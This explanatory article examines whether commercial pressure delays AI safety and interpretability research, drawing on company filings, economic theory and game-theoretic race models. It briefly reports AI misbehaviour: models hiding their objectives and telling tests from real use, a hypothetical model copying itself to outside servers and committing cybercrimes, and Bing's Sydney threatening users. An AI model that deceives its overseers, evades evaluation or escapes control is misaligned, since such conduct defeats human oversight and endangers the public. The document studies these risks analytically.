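# Whether profit motives delay safety research and interpretability tools in commercial AI development

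## What would it mean for the profit motive to delay safety research?

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train artificial intelligence models at or near the highest level of capability. They also pay for much of the research into making these models safe and understandable, which raises the question of whether their need to earn money holds that research back. This is hard to test because a company can hold research back in several ways, and any claim that research is late has to specify what it is late compared with.

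### What the companies sell

Frontier AI companies mostly sell access to their models. Individuals pay a monthly fee for a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude, while businesses connect their own software to a model and pay for how much they use it. Anthropic disclosed its finances in a prospectus in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of that year came from customers who paid by usage, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026). Individual users help bring in the bigger accounts. Anthropic counts on people who try Claude on their own to argue for it at work, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026).

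An AI company spends much of the money before any comes in. Its largest expense is compute, the computing power used to train, study or run AI models. In 2025 Anthropic took in nearly $4.6 billion and spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure alone, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). A company also has to book capacity years ahead, without knowing how much its customers will want. Anthropic has promised Google, Amazon and Microsoft a total of at least $269 billion, and it owes most of that whether or not it uses the machines.

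Investors cover the gap, though in Anthropic's case it is smaller than the headlines suggest. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held about $131 billion of it. The financial pressure therefore comes more from future commitments and shareholders' expectations than from past spending. An Associated Press report carried by WPXI put Anthropic's market value at $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading in November 2026, a price investors would pay only if they expected very large profits later. The "profit motive" therefore means the need to bring in revenue and give investors a return, and it can put strong pressure on a company that is still making a loss. It need not be the only motive. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which is legally required to balance shareholders' interests against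 the public good.

### What the safety teams do

Safety research is meant to prevent harm from AI systems. At frontier AI companies, it includes alignment, evaluation, monitoring and interpretability. Capability research is meant to make AI systems able to do more, or to do it more cheaply.

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. Anthropic's *Alignment* team page lists methods, environments and datasets for training Claude to be helpful, harmless and honest. One such dataset might contain thousands of questions to which the right reply is "I don't know", to train the model to give that reply instead of inventing an answer.

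Evaluation means testing a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, usually before release. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that in 2025 several companies tested their new models and could not rule out that they could help a novice develop biological weapons. The companies released the models with extra safeguards. Monitoring means watching what models do once they are in use. In August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) doing research and engineering at any one time. It screened every action before the agent could take it and blocked about one decision in 47,000, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

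Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour by studying what happens inside it. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application. A researcher could record the numbers the model computes as it processes the application, look for a pattern that tracks the applicant's postcode, suppress that pattern and run the application again. If the model now approves the loan, the postcode mattered. An explanation system is a second system that runs beside a model and generates reasons for its decisions. It might give low income as a plausible reason for this rejection, but if the postcode determined the decision, the explanation would lack faithfulness, which is the degree to which an explanation gives the real cause of a decision.

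The border between safety and capability research is blurry. A model that stops inventing facts, for example, is both safer and a better product. Safety research is commercially useful when it also makes a product more reliable or easier to sell. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* describes how Anthropic courts business customers by stressing how seriously it takes safety, which gives the company an obvious reason to do some of this work.

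Any total for safety research depends on how work that serves both safety and capability is classified. When Anthropic measured its own use of compute in 2026, it counted work as capability work if it served both purposes equally. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, favour a similar approach. They want a definition that could support limits on capability research, and they would rather count a harmless project as capability work than let a company avoid the limit by relabelling its projects. They concede that no workable definition can track which projects end up improving capabilities. A strict rule like theirs reduces the measured size of a safety programme even when the amount of work stays the same.

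### Too small, late, withheld or unused

A company might be developing a tool that reads a model's internal activity and warns when the model is concealing its objectives. A critic might complain that the research is too small, because the company has put three people on a problem that needs thirty. Or the company might assign thirty people, but only two years after it began selling models that needed the tool, so the research came later than it could have. The company might also finish the tool and keep it private, so that universities, regulators and rivals cannot use it. Or it might publish the method while its own product team leaves the tool switched off because it slows down every answer.

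These complaints need different evidence. Budgets and staff numbers help show how much safety research a company does. Establishing that research was late requires knowing when the company could have started, when it did start, and when the models that needed the result went on sale. Withheld research is the hardest to document because outsiders see neither the result nor the decision to withhold it. Finding out whether a company uses its own results requires looking at how it trains and releases products, and its published papers are little help.

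Only the complaint about lateness describes a delay in the company's own research. Withholding results delays other people's research, because they have to repeat the work, and leaving a finished tool unused delays the protection it was built to provide. Not every instance is evidence of a profit motive. A company may withhold a result because of spillover, the part of the result's value that goes to others, including rivals, rather than to whoever paid for the research. It may also withhold a result because it worries that publishing the details of a detector would teach people how to evade it.

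### Compared with what?

One possible comparison is with the same firm without profit pressure. This comparison bears most directly on cause, and it involves crowding out, in which one kind of work displaces another that needs the same money, people or compute. For example, a product launch crowds out interpretability work if it takes over chips that an interpretability team had reserved. But the imaginary firm has to be specified carefully, because without the hope of profit Anthropic would probably never have received most of its $141.1 billion. A critic will tend to picture a company with the same money and more patient owners, while a defender will picture a much poorer company.

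A more demanding standard is the level of safety research that would be best for society. A firm could do as much safety research as an otherwise identical firm with no profit motive and still fall short of this standard because of externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction and that the firm therefore doesn't count. Economists have general reasons to expect companies to underinvest when such costs are large, and in AI they could be very large. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. People also disagree sharply about the best level of safety research, since it depends on how dangerous they think AI is. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that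 AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Someone who thinks the chance is a thousand times smaller could consistently favor a far smaller safety budget.

The remaining standard compares safety research with the pace of capability research. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) quotes Anthropic's prospectus, which warns that using AI to speed up the company's own research may make its models' capabilities advance faster than its ability to develop and check safety measures. A company can close that gap by hiring more safety researchers or by slowing capability research. Amodei described the second option to CNBC, saying that a firm able to drive at 200 miles an hour might choose to drive at 90 and spend the rest of its effort on building the model properly.

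### A budget that grows and shrinks at once

As an invented example, suppose a company spends 100 units a year on research, including 10 on safety. Some years later, it spends 500, including 30 on safety.

| | Before | After | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All research | 100 | 500 | 5 times |
| Safety research | 10 | 30 | 3 times |
| Other research | 90 | 470 | 5.2 times |
| Safety share of all research | 10% | 6% | 0.6 times |

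Safety spending has tripled, but total spending has grown fivefold, so safety's share has fallen from 10% to 6%. To keep its old share, safety spending would have had to reach 50 rather than 30. The company can therefore truthfully say that safety spending has tripled, and a critic can also be right that its share has fallen by two fifths.

The example can also show the effect on timing if we count all the other research as capability research and assume that an interpretability tool takes 60 units of safety work and each new generation of models takes 180 units of capability work. Under the old budget, the tool takes six years and a new generation comes out every two years, so three generations come out while researchers are building it. Under the new budget, the tool takes two years, but a new generation comes out about every four and a half months, so five come out in that time. The new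 budget therefore produces the tool four years sooner, but two more generations of models come out before it is ready.

Whether that is a delay depends on how long safety research stays useful. If a finished tool works on whatever model is current, the absolute amount of work matters most, and the company has improved. The relative amount matters if researchers have to rebuild the tool for every generation, and in that case the company is falling behind. In practice, tripling a research team seldom cuts the time to a third. The faster generations do have a real parallel, though, since the nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research found Anthropic developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to the report on WPXI.

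Under the other two standards, the answer depends on what we assume. Without profit-seeking investors, the company might have had only 120 units to spend and given 15% of them, or 18, to safety. That is a larger share than it actually gives but less than the 30 units it actually spends, so on this assumption profit increased safety research. If patient owners had the same 500 units and also chose 15%, safety would get 75, which means profit pressure reduced safety spending by 45. The remaining standard is the level of spending that would be best for society. If that level is 60, the tripled budget covers half of what is needed, and if it is 25, the budget is already more than enough.

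The share of compute that goes to safety research should be interpreted with particular caution. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public be able to track how compute is allocated. Safety research usually needs less compute than training a very large model, as Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) notes, and some of it depends more on human expertise, a limitation that Anthropic acknowledges, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026). One huge training run can therefore lower safety's share for a week even if safety researchers have lost no resources.

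### What "systematically" requires

The claim that profit systematically delays safety research means that delays recur across companies and years, and that profit causes them. A single episode cannot establish or refute this. For example, Anthropic delayed the initial training of an advanced model by more than a month to better protect its technology against theft, but one such decision does not support a general rule.

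If the profit motive delays safety research, that research should shrink, slip or go unpublished when pressure for revenue rises, and recover when the pressure eases. Companies with owners who are willing to wait longer for returns should do more of it, or do it sooner. Laboratories in universities and charities that work on the same problems with similar resources should not show the same delay. If they do, something other than profit is probably responsible, at least in part. There are four main other explanations, and any of them can operate alongside profit.

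Scientific difficulty is the most obvious other reason safety research might be delayed. Models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and Anthropic warns that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result", as Nolan reports. Bengio and colleagues likewise find that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which makes testing before release less reliable. A company with no shareholders would face the same difficulty. Still, the difficulty is partly linked to profit, because models grew harder to test as companies made them more capable, partly in order to sell them.

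Researchers are also scarce. Money cannot quickly produce people with years of experience in a young field, and a company that triples its salaries may only draw them away from a university or a rival. AI could ease this shortage. Anthropic's models increasingly do its research, including its safety research, although the company warns that misaligned models could undermine that work. The profit motive can worsen the shortage of safety researchers too, for instance when a capability team outbids a safety team for the same engineer.

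People also sincerely disagree about which work is useful. A research director might fund little interpretability research because she believes that better testing will protect people sooner. It is very hard for outsiders to tell a sincere judgement from a convenient one. thezvi complains that Anthropic's prospectus treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering matter, and suspects that the company wants to sound normal to investors. But executives who honestly believed that alignment was ordinary engineering would have written much the same document.

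Rivalry between states could lead companies to rush even if nobody stood to make money. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that authoritarian governments could use AI to build surveillance states, and says it is committed to working with free societies to prevent this. A company that believes this has a reason besides profit to stay ahead of foreign competitors. A state-owned laboratory might rush for the same reason.

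## Why might a company that seeks profit do too little safety research?

A company that seeks profit compares what a research project will cost with what it will earn. Safety research is often a poor investment by that measure, because much of its value goes to people who never pay the company or to rivals who can copy the result, or comes so far in the future that investors discount it heavily. Some safety research is a very good investment, though, because customers want it.

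### Harm to people outside the sale

A company may do too little safety research because some of the harm from its products falls on people who neither sell nor buy them, which economists call an externality. If a customer pays for an image generator and uses it to make a fake nude picture of a classmate, the classmate bears the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses intimate images made without consent as its example of such an externality. It adds that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are spread thinly, appear late or are hard to trace to their source.

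Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, separates accidents that hurt customers from accidents that hurt strangers. Customers who know that a product is dangerous will pay less for it, so the company loses money even if nobody sues. Strangers don't buy the product, so they can't put the same pressure on the company. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI products, imagines a model still in testing that copies itself to outside servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. Courts can make the company pay for some of the harm, but it can't pay more than it owns, which matters most in the largest accidents.

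Even customers can protect themselves only if they can judge the product. Trout thinks the everyday reliability of chatbots is fairly easy to judge, since reviewers and published tests cover it. But a business that builds a model deep into its operations may find the risks much harder to foresee.

The externality shrinks when outsiders hold the company responsible for the harm it causes. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?*, an essay arguing that money does more for safety than ethics does, describes a case involving xAI's chatbot Grok. In late December 2025, users began generating sexualised images of real people with it. The essay reports 4.4 million images in nine days, 1.8 million of them sexualised depictions of women. xAI at first sent journalists an automated reply. After California's attorney general opened an investigation, the company introduced technical restrictions and limited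 image generation to paying subscribers. This order of events fits the essay's argument, but reporters were already asking questions, so the investigation may not have been the only pressure.

### Results that rivals can use

The economists Richard Nelson (1959) and Kenneth Arrow (1962) gave reasons to expect private companies to do too little basic research. Such research often produces ideas that anyone can use, so the company that paid for it keeps only part of the value, and the rest, called spillover, goes to others.

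*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) applies this reasoning to benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare AI models. One group's use of a public benchmark doesn't stop another group from using it, and regulators and business customers rely on the results without having paid for the test. The problem gets worse as models improve, because tests become too easy and someone has to keep replacing them.

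As an invented example, suppose a study of how models conceal their objectives would cost $10 million.

| Who benefits | Value of the study |
|---|---|
| The company that pays for it | $6 million |
| Its rivals | $5 million |
| The public | $20 million |
| Total | $31 million |

The company would spend $10 million on the study and gain only $6 million, so it declines, and society loses a net benefit of $21 million. The company would decide differently if its rivals shared the cost, because the companies together would gain $11 million, enough to justify the study even if none of them cared about the public. It would also decide differently if the law made it pay for a little over a fifth of the public harm that the study would prevent, because its gain from the study would then exceed $10 million.

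The company could instead do the study and keep the result secret. But secrecy helps only if the lead over its rivals is worth at least the missing $4 million. That is more likely if the result improves the product than if it mainly protects strangers. The public would also lose any protection that rivals could have built with the result.

### Payoffs that arrive late

Investors usually want a minimum yearly return before they will commit money. A future benefit's value to them today is the benefit divided by one plus that return, once for every year they have to wait. A benefit of $100 million in five years is worth about $78 million today to an investor who requires 5% a year ($100 million / 1.05⁵), but only about $27 million to one who requires 30% ($100 million / 1.3⁵). If safety research that would produce this benefit costs $50 million today, the first investor would approve it and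 the second would reject it.

| Wait for a benefit of $100 million | Value today at 5% | Value today at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $95 million | $77 million |
| 5 years | $78 million | $27 million |
| 10 years | $61 million | $7 million |

Investors who require a high return from young companies aren't necessarily short-sighted, since they lose their money on many of them and need large gains on the others to make up for it. A high required return makes any research with late payoffs less attractive, including slow capability research and cancer trials that take many years. It therefore holds safety research back relative to capability research only where safety research takes longer to pay off.

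A company that seeks profit may neglect safety research that does little for its reputation. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) examined the incentives that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have to pursue different kinds of safety research. One kind is research into whether AI systems will try to gain money, influence or other power to reach their goals. Most of that danger lies with more advanced systems, so studying it now does less for a company's reputation than fixing a fault that customers can already see.

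### Safety work that pays for itself

Other safety research brings in money quickly. A language model that has only learned to predict text may answer a question with another question, because lists of questions are common on the internet. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's judgements of the model's answers to make it more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Researchers first developed RLHF as a safety technique, but Delaney and colleagues judge that its largest benefit to companies is a more helpful product. A company that wants to sell a chatbot therefore has a strong commercial reason to fund this research.

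A company has reason to do safety research that earns it more than it costs, even if most of the benefit goes to others. Suppose a technique costs $10 million to develop, earns the company $40 million and is worth $400 million to everyone else. The company gets only an eleventh of the total value, but it still makes a $30 million profit, so it goes ahead. It may still do less of this research than would be best for society.

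Companies have commercial reasons to do a good deal of safety research. They need robustness, which means acceptable behaviour in unusual situations, before they can sell AI for surgery or driving. Microsoft saw the consequences of poor robustness when its Bing chatbot adopted an alter ego called Sydney and threatened users. A reputation for safety attracts customers and staff, and companies that must satisfy a regulator have a reason to develop better tests.

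*Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* predicts that AI safety will follow cybersecurity, where a large industry grew up once breaches became expensive. It also argues that paying customers give quick feedback, whereas a charity may spend a year on work that turns out to be useless. Charities can also lose their funding suddenly. The FTX Future Fund gave roughly $32 million to AI safety projects in about six months before it collapsed in 2022.

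If this is right, profit could produce far more safety research than good intentions would. But this depends on what customers pay for, and Kat Woods, whom the essay quotes, argues that they mostly care about improving their own lives and seldom about whether a purchase improves the world. A company will quickly learn from customers whether its chatbot is pleasant to use, but not whether a much more capable successor would deceive its developers.

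### A different mix

Profit can both increase and reduce the total amount of safety research. Revenue pays for researchers and compute, and customers reward some of the work, but research that protects outsiders, helps rivals or pays off years later is unattractive to a company seeking profit. Theory alone can't settle which effect is larger. Profit should change the mix of research more than the total, and the change in the mix is easier to predict, because all of these incentives favour work that improves the current product.

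The same split can appear within a single field. Delaney and colleagues expect companies that study human feedback to concentrate on refining RLHF, which pays off soon and fairly reliably. They expect less interest in debate, a method in which two AI systems criticise each other's arguments before a human judge, because it still needs years of research. Trout likewise suspects the shortage is in exploratory research, since companies have already refined RLHF extensively.

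Some safety research can even harm the company that does it. Researchers sometimes build a small model with a dangerous trait, such as a tendency to deceive, to study that trait safely. Delaney and colleagues note that the results could encourage new regulation, and that a court may be more likely to find a company negligent if it demonstrably knew about a danger. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that companies may also avoid studying or publicising harms from products already on the market if those harms could reduce sales. It cites lawsuits alleging that Character.AI's chatbots encouraged self-harm among teenagers. The lawsuits are evidence of possible harm, but they don't establish that the company avoided researching it.

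In 2024, Delaney and colleagues expected companies to still have little incentive to study these deliberately flawed models and two other subjects. One was the danger that arises when several AI systems interact, where it may be unclear whose system is to blame. The other was the search for new kinds of AI that are safe by design, perhaps with a mathematical proof. That search is a long-term bet and seems unlikely to improve current products.

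Interpretability fits the prediction less well. Most customers never see it and its economic benefits are indirect, yet it was the second-largest category among the papers Delaney and colleagues collected. They suggest that it helps companies recruit technical staff and may lead to better models, but also that the number of papers may reflect Anthropic's particular values and history. If the second explanation is right, a company's values, as well as profit, can affect which kinds of safety research it does.

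A survey of machine learning experts weakly supports the prediction. Trout reports that 70% wanted society to give safety research more priority or much more. When the survey's examples included everyday problems such as biased decisions, a similar share wanted more, but fewer wanted "much more". Trout infers that catastrophic risks are especially neglected. That may be so, but the respondents' opinions about priorities are poor evidence of what companies spend.

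### Could a company simply choose to do more?

Some critics of the industry argue that a company couldn't keep paying for unprofitable safety research, even if its founders wanted to. Training a frontier model takes so much compute that only large technology companies and big investors can pay for it, and they expect a profit. If a company gave up revenue for safety beyond what it needed to avoid lawsuits, its backers could move their money and chips to a rival, leaving only profit-maximising companies at the frontier.

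This argument is strongest for a company that will soon need more money. Anthropic has enough cash to pay for a lot of unprofitable research, although its commitments to compute suppliers exceed that cash. The argument also gives more reason to doubt companies' voluntary promises and lobbying than their technical research, because even a company that cares only about profit will do safety research that improves its product.

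Charities and governments therefore don't need to fund safety work that a company would do anyway. If a foundation pays a university $2 million for an improvement to RLHF that a company would have published two months later, it has mostly saved the company $2 million. The grant may also weaken the company's incentive to spend on safety, by preventing some of the visible failures that push companies to do so. Outside money should achieve more when it funds research that companies have little reason to do themselves.

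Testing is an exception because companies have good reasons to do it. But Delaney and colleagues point out that companies also have reasons to design tests that are easy to pass. Paying an outside tester only partly solves this if companies prefer testers with easier tests. Independent funding can therefore be useful even when companies already do a lot of testing.

### When the customers are businesses too

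When a business builds a frontier AI company's model into its own product, both can spend money on safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies this with game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide. In the paper, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot for their customers. If the chatbot gives someone bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The provider can reduce such mistakes by giving the model more safety training, and each agency can train it further on its own data.

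The game has four stages:

1. The provider decides how much to invest in safety.
2. Each client bargains with the provider over the fee for access.
3. Each client decides how much safety training to add.
4. The clients decide how much to produce and compete for customers.

Everyone maximises profit and anticipates the later stages, so Tsoy solves the game from the end backwards. In simplified notation, a client's cost for each unit it produces is

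c = a + b / n^β

Here c is the sum of ordinary production costs and the costs of safety accidents, n is the amount of effective safety data, and a is the cost that would remain if the model were perfectly trained. b sets the extra cost of having too little safety data, and β determines how quickly more data reduces it. If a is $10, b is $1 and β is 0.5, each halving of the extra cost takes four times as much data, so c is $11 when n is 1, $10.50 when n is 4 and $10.25 when n is 16.

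A client's own data counts fully towards n. The provider's data counts for less because it is less specific to the client's business, but it helps every client.

Clients have a strong reason to invest, because a client with lower costs can take business from the others. Part of its gain comes at their expense, so clients generally invest more than would maximise the whole industry's profit. For example, if there are five clients, β is 0.5, and their products score 0.5 on Tsoy's 0-to-1 scale of similarity, Tsoy's formulas imply that clients aim for about 76% more safety data than would maximise industry profit. That is still slightly less than the best amount when consumers' gains from cheaper products are also counted. If the products are very similar, clients exceed that amount too.

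The provider may invest too little in safety because it collects only part of the benefit. Its safety training helps every client, and the clients would together pay for more of it, but each negotiates its own fee separately. Suppose the provider charges a subscription that captures half of each client's gain, and that 100 pieces of its data are worth 10 of a client's own. As long as clients still do some training themselves, the formulas imply that the provider gathers only about a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry.

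When a provider does too little safety training, the final product isn't always less safe. Clients who add their own training make up for what the provider left out, though at a higher cost. The product ends up less safe only where the best plan would have the provider train the model beyond the level clients would reach on their own.

Tsoy also finds that the provider invests more when it charges for subscriptions than when it charges for usage, because a usage fee works like a tax on every sale and reduces how much clients produce. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from customers who pay by usage, so the case with lower investment may be the more realistic one.

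### Minimum safety rules in Tsoy's model

A regulator could require a minimum level of safety in the clients' finished products. This has an effect only if the minimum is higher than the level clients would reach anyway. They then invest more to meet it, and the provider invests at least as much as before. The regulator could instead set a minimum for the provider's model. Clients may then cut back their own training, but never by enough to reduce the combined level of safety.

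Tsoy contrasts this with an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, in which weak safety rules could reduce safety. That model had only one client and described the costs of safety differently. Whether a weak rule would be harmless or counterproductive in practice depends partly on which model is closer to the real market.

Strict rules also reduce profits in Tsoy's model, and if they are strict enough, clients may stop using AI or the provider may leave the market. Fines for accidents increase safety investment but reduce profits too. Subsidies increase safety investment without reducing profits, but the government has to fund them. All these results assume perfect enforcement, including effective audits and fines large enough to make companies comply.

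### What the model leaves out

Tsoy's model covers fairly minor errors that become predictably rarer as developers add training data, and leaves out catastrophic risks. In the model, developers improve safety by collecting more data for known methods, which is the kind of work a profit-seeking company has the most reason to do. A decision to fund a new interpretability method, which might fail completely, would need a different model.

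The basic calculation includes harm to strangers only if it costs a client money, for example through a fine or a damaged reputation. The main measure of welfare also leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers. Tsoy adds that harm in an extension, where the best level of safety investment can go up or down. More investment makes each use safer, but it also makes the product cheaper to provide, so people use it more, and some of those uses still cause accidents.

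The basic version also assumes that the provider isn't liable for accidents. In another extension, Tsoy lets the regulator move part of the clients' existing liability to the provider. Safety investment stays the same, because the provider recovers the cost through higher fees. But new liability, added to what clients already owe, increases investment if more training can prevent most of the accidents. Otherwise, it mainly reduces profits, and safety investment can fall.

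## Does competition between AI companies push safety work back?

A company that wants to be careful may still hurry if it expects a less careful rival to overtake it. Researchers have built several mathematical models of this, and in most of them competition can reduce safety. The researchers usually assume that care slows a company down and that being first brings a large reward. Where those assumptions fail, competition does much less harm and can even improve safety.

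### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. A team with capability 0.9 and safety 0.5 scores 0.4, so it loses to a team with capability 0.6 and safety 0.1, which scores 0.5.

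Only the winner's safety level affects the outcome. If it is 0.1, the AI has a 10% chance of working and a 90% chance of causing a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that this assumes a disaster hurts every team equally. A team values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

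Suppose there are two teams with capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and each knows the other's capability. The leader is ahead by 0.3, so the follower can win only if its safety is more than 0.3 below the leader's. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win with a safety of just under s − 0.3, and winning is then worth about s − 0.3 to it. If the follower lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e), which is the chance that the leader's AI works multiplied by the value of a rival's success. The follower has no reason to overtake as long as

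s − 0.3 ≤ s(1 − e), or s ≤ 0.3 / e

The leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, which matches the paper's formula. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%. If the leader chose a safety of 0.5 instead, the follower could win with a safety of 0.19, and the follower would prefer that 19% chance of success to letting the leader win. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader can raise its safety to 0.6, which lowers the chance of disaster to 40%. At an enmity of 0.3 or below, the leader can choose total safety.

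The paper also gives formulas for the average risk when capabilities vary at random. If they range from 0 to 1, the chances of disaster are:

| What the teams know | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| Only their own | 56% | 67% | 72% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

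In these cases, more teams and more hostility both raise the risk. With five teams, the runner-up is usually closer to the leader, so the leader can take fewer precautions without losing its lead. The teams are safest when they don't know any team's capabilities, including their own, because a team that doesn't know it is behind has less reason to take risks. However, at an enmity of 0.5, the teams are safer if they know everyone's capabilities than if they know only their own.

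The risk also depends on how much a team gains by cutting corners. If capabilities range from 0 to 4, dropping all precautions helps a team much less, and two fully hostile teams that know each other's capabilities cause a disaster 23% of the time instead of 67%. If each team knows only its own capability and the range is the same, adding teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

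These percentages are not forecasts. In the model, each team chooses once and the race ends with a single winner, whereas real companies release one AI system after another. The model also treats safety as precautions on one project, so its results don't directly show how much research a company will fund. Profit affects the results only through enmity, which is high for a company that would lose all its customers to the winner and lower for one that could still be quite profitable in second place.

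### When rivals can hold back together

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) treats the race between AI companies as a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all of them were careful, but each has a reason to rush. The numbers in the following invented example are what one company earns, depending on its own choice and its rival's.

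| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 6 | 1 |
| Company rushes | 8 | 3 |

The company earns more by rushing, whether its rival rushes or is careful. The same is true for the rival, so both rush and each earns 3, when each could have earned 6 if both had been careful. Trust alone doesn't solve this, because a company that is certain its rival will be careful still earns more by rushing.

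Askell and colleagues name five conditions that make cooperation easier. One is trust between the companies, and the other four correspond to the numbers in the table: companies gain a lot when all are careful, lose a lot when all rush, lose little by being careful alone and gain little by rushing alone. If customers or courts punished reckless companies enough to cut the reward for rushing alone from 8 to 5, a company would do better by being careful whenever it thought its rival was more than two-thirds likely to be careful. If the reward for being careful alone also rose from 1 to 2, a likelihood of just over half would be enough.

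"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" assumes that the first company to release a product gains a lasting advantage. The paper concedes that this may be wrong, because later entrants can copy the pioneer's research and learn from its mistakes. Drug companies also gain by being early, but the paper argues that they don't race to the bottom on safety because regulators, courts and customers make it very expensive to sell a dangerous drug. If this is right, competition damages safety mainly where companies don't have to pay heavily for failures.

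Buyers can push companies toward safety only if they can tell which product is safer. Askell and colleagues compare AI to aviation software, which passengers can't inspect. When buyers can't judge safety, a careful company struggles to charge more for it. Where accidents are frequent enough for customers to notice, competition can increase safety instead. Tsoy, for example, finds that competing client firms invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's profit. But customers can't learn about catastrophes by trial and error.

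### Companies that can change their speed

Some newer models let companies respond to one another during the race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, slower than the companies' top speed. Once the more advanced company gets ahead of that knowledge, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

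Suppose both companies' capabilities are exactly at the limit that safety knowledge can handle. If they race, each company's profit grows by 10% a year. If they pace themselves to safety knowledge, which advances at 40% of top speed, profit grows by 4%. In the simplest version, where the yearly risk is constant beyond the limit, pacing together is worth more than racing together if

yearly risk > (1 − 0.4) × 10% = 6%

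When the risk of a disaster is low, both companies race. When it is somewhat higher, they may race or slow down, depending on what each expects the other to do. When it is high enough, both slow down. The companies care only about profit, and they slow down because a disaster would end their income.

In the bleaker model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the winner's advantage keeps companies racing however large the catastrophe would be. Fudenberg and Koh's model is more optimistic partly because a company can see its rival slow down and can respond. When companies hide their newest capabilities for a while, a mutual slowdown is harder to sustain, because a company that secretly keeps racing can build a bigger lead before its rival notices.

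Although this seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowledge makes a race more dangerous, the teams in their model learn how strong their rivals are, whereas the companies in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) learn whether a rival is holding back. Fudenberg and Koh also find a drawback to detecting this faster, which is that each company can be tempted to wait for the other to stop first. If detection is very slow, though, neither company may ever stop.

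In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, safety knowledge advances at the same rate whatever the companies do, so racing delays safety research only relative to capabilities. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) describes a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each company divides a limited budget between safety and speed. As more companies join, each spends a larger share on speed, leaving a smaller share for safety.

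When enough companies compete to build AGI, they keep racing even though they expect it to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained why in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. A rival's catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win. More money per company always makes AGI arrive sooner, but it reduces the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives if there are few companies and increases that risk if there are many. Profit-seeking investors could therefore make the same company safer or more dangerous, depending on how many rivals it has.

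Competition can also make companies wait too long. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, consider two companies that can release a product now or test it first. An early release wins a larger share of the market, which encourages them to rush. They're more likely to rush if their systems are similar, because both will probably turn out to be safe if one does. A company that waited would then face a strong rival with a head start. But when testing reveals little, each may prefer to wait and learn from the other's release whether the technology is dangerous. The companies may then release later than would maximise their joint profit.

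### Does safety work really slow a company down?

Most of these models assume that safety conflicts with speed. In *To regulate or not* (2019), for example, careful developers pay an extra cost at every step and move more slowly than careless ones. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) gives a reason to expect such a conflict in research: large training experiments use staff and compute that could have gone to safety research.

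Competition between AI companies could plausibly delay work on distant dangers, but it is much less likely to delay commercially useful safety work such as RLHF. A company in a close race has strong reason to speed up that work, as well as interpretability tools that help engineers find faults quickly. Competition should push back safety research only when the research takes more time or money from product development than it returns.

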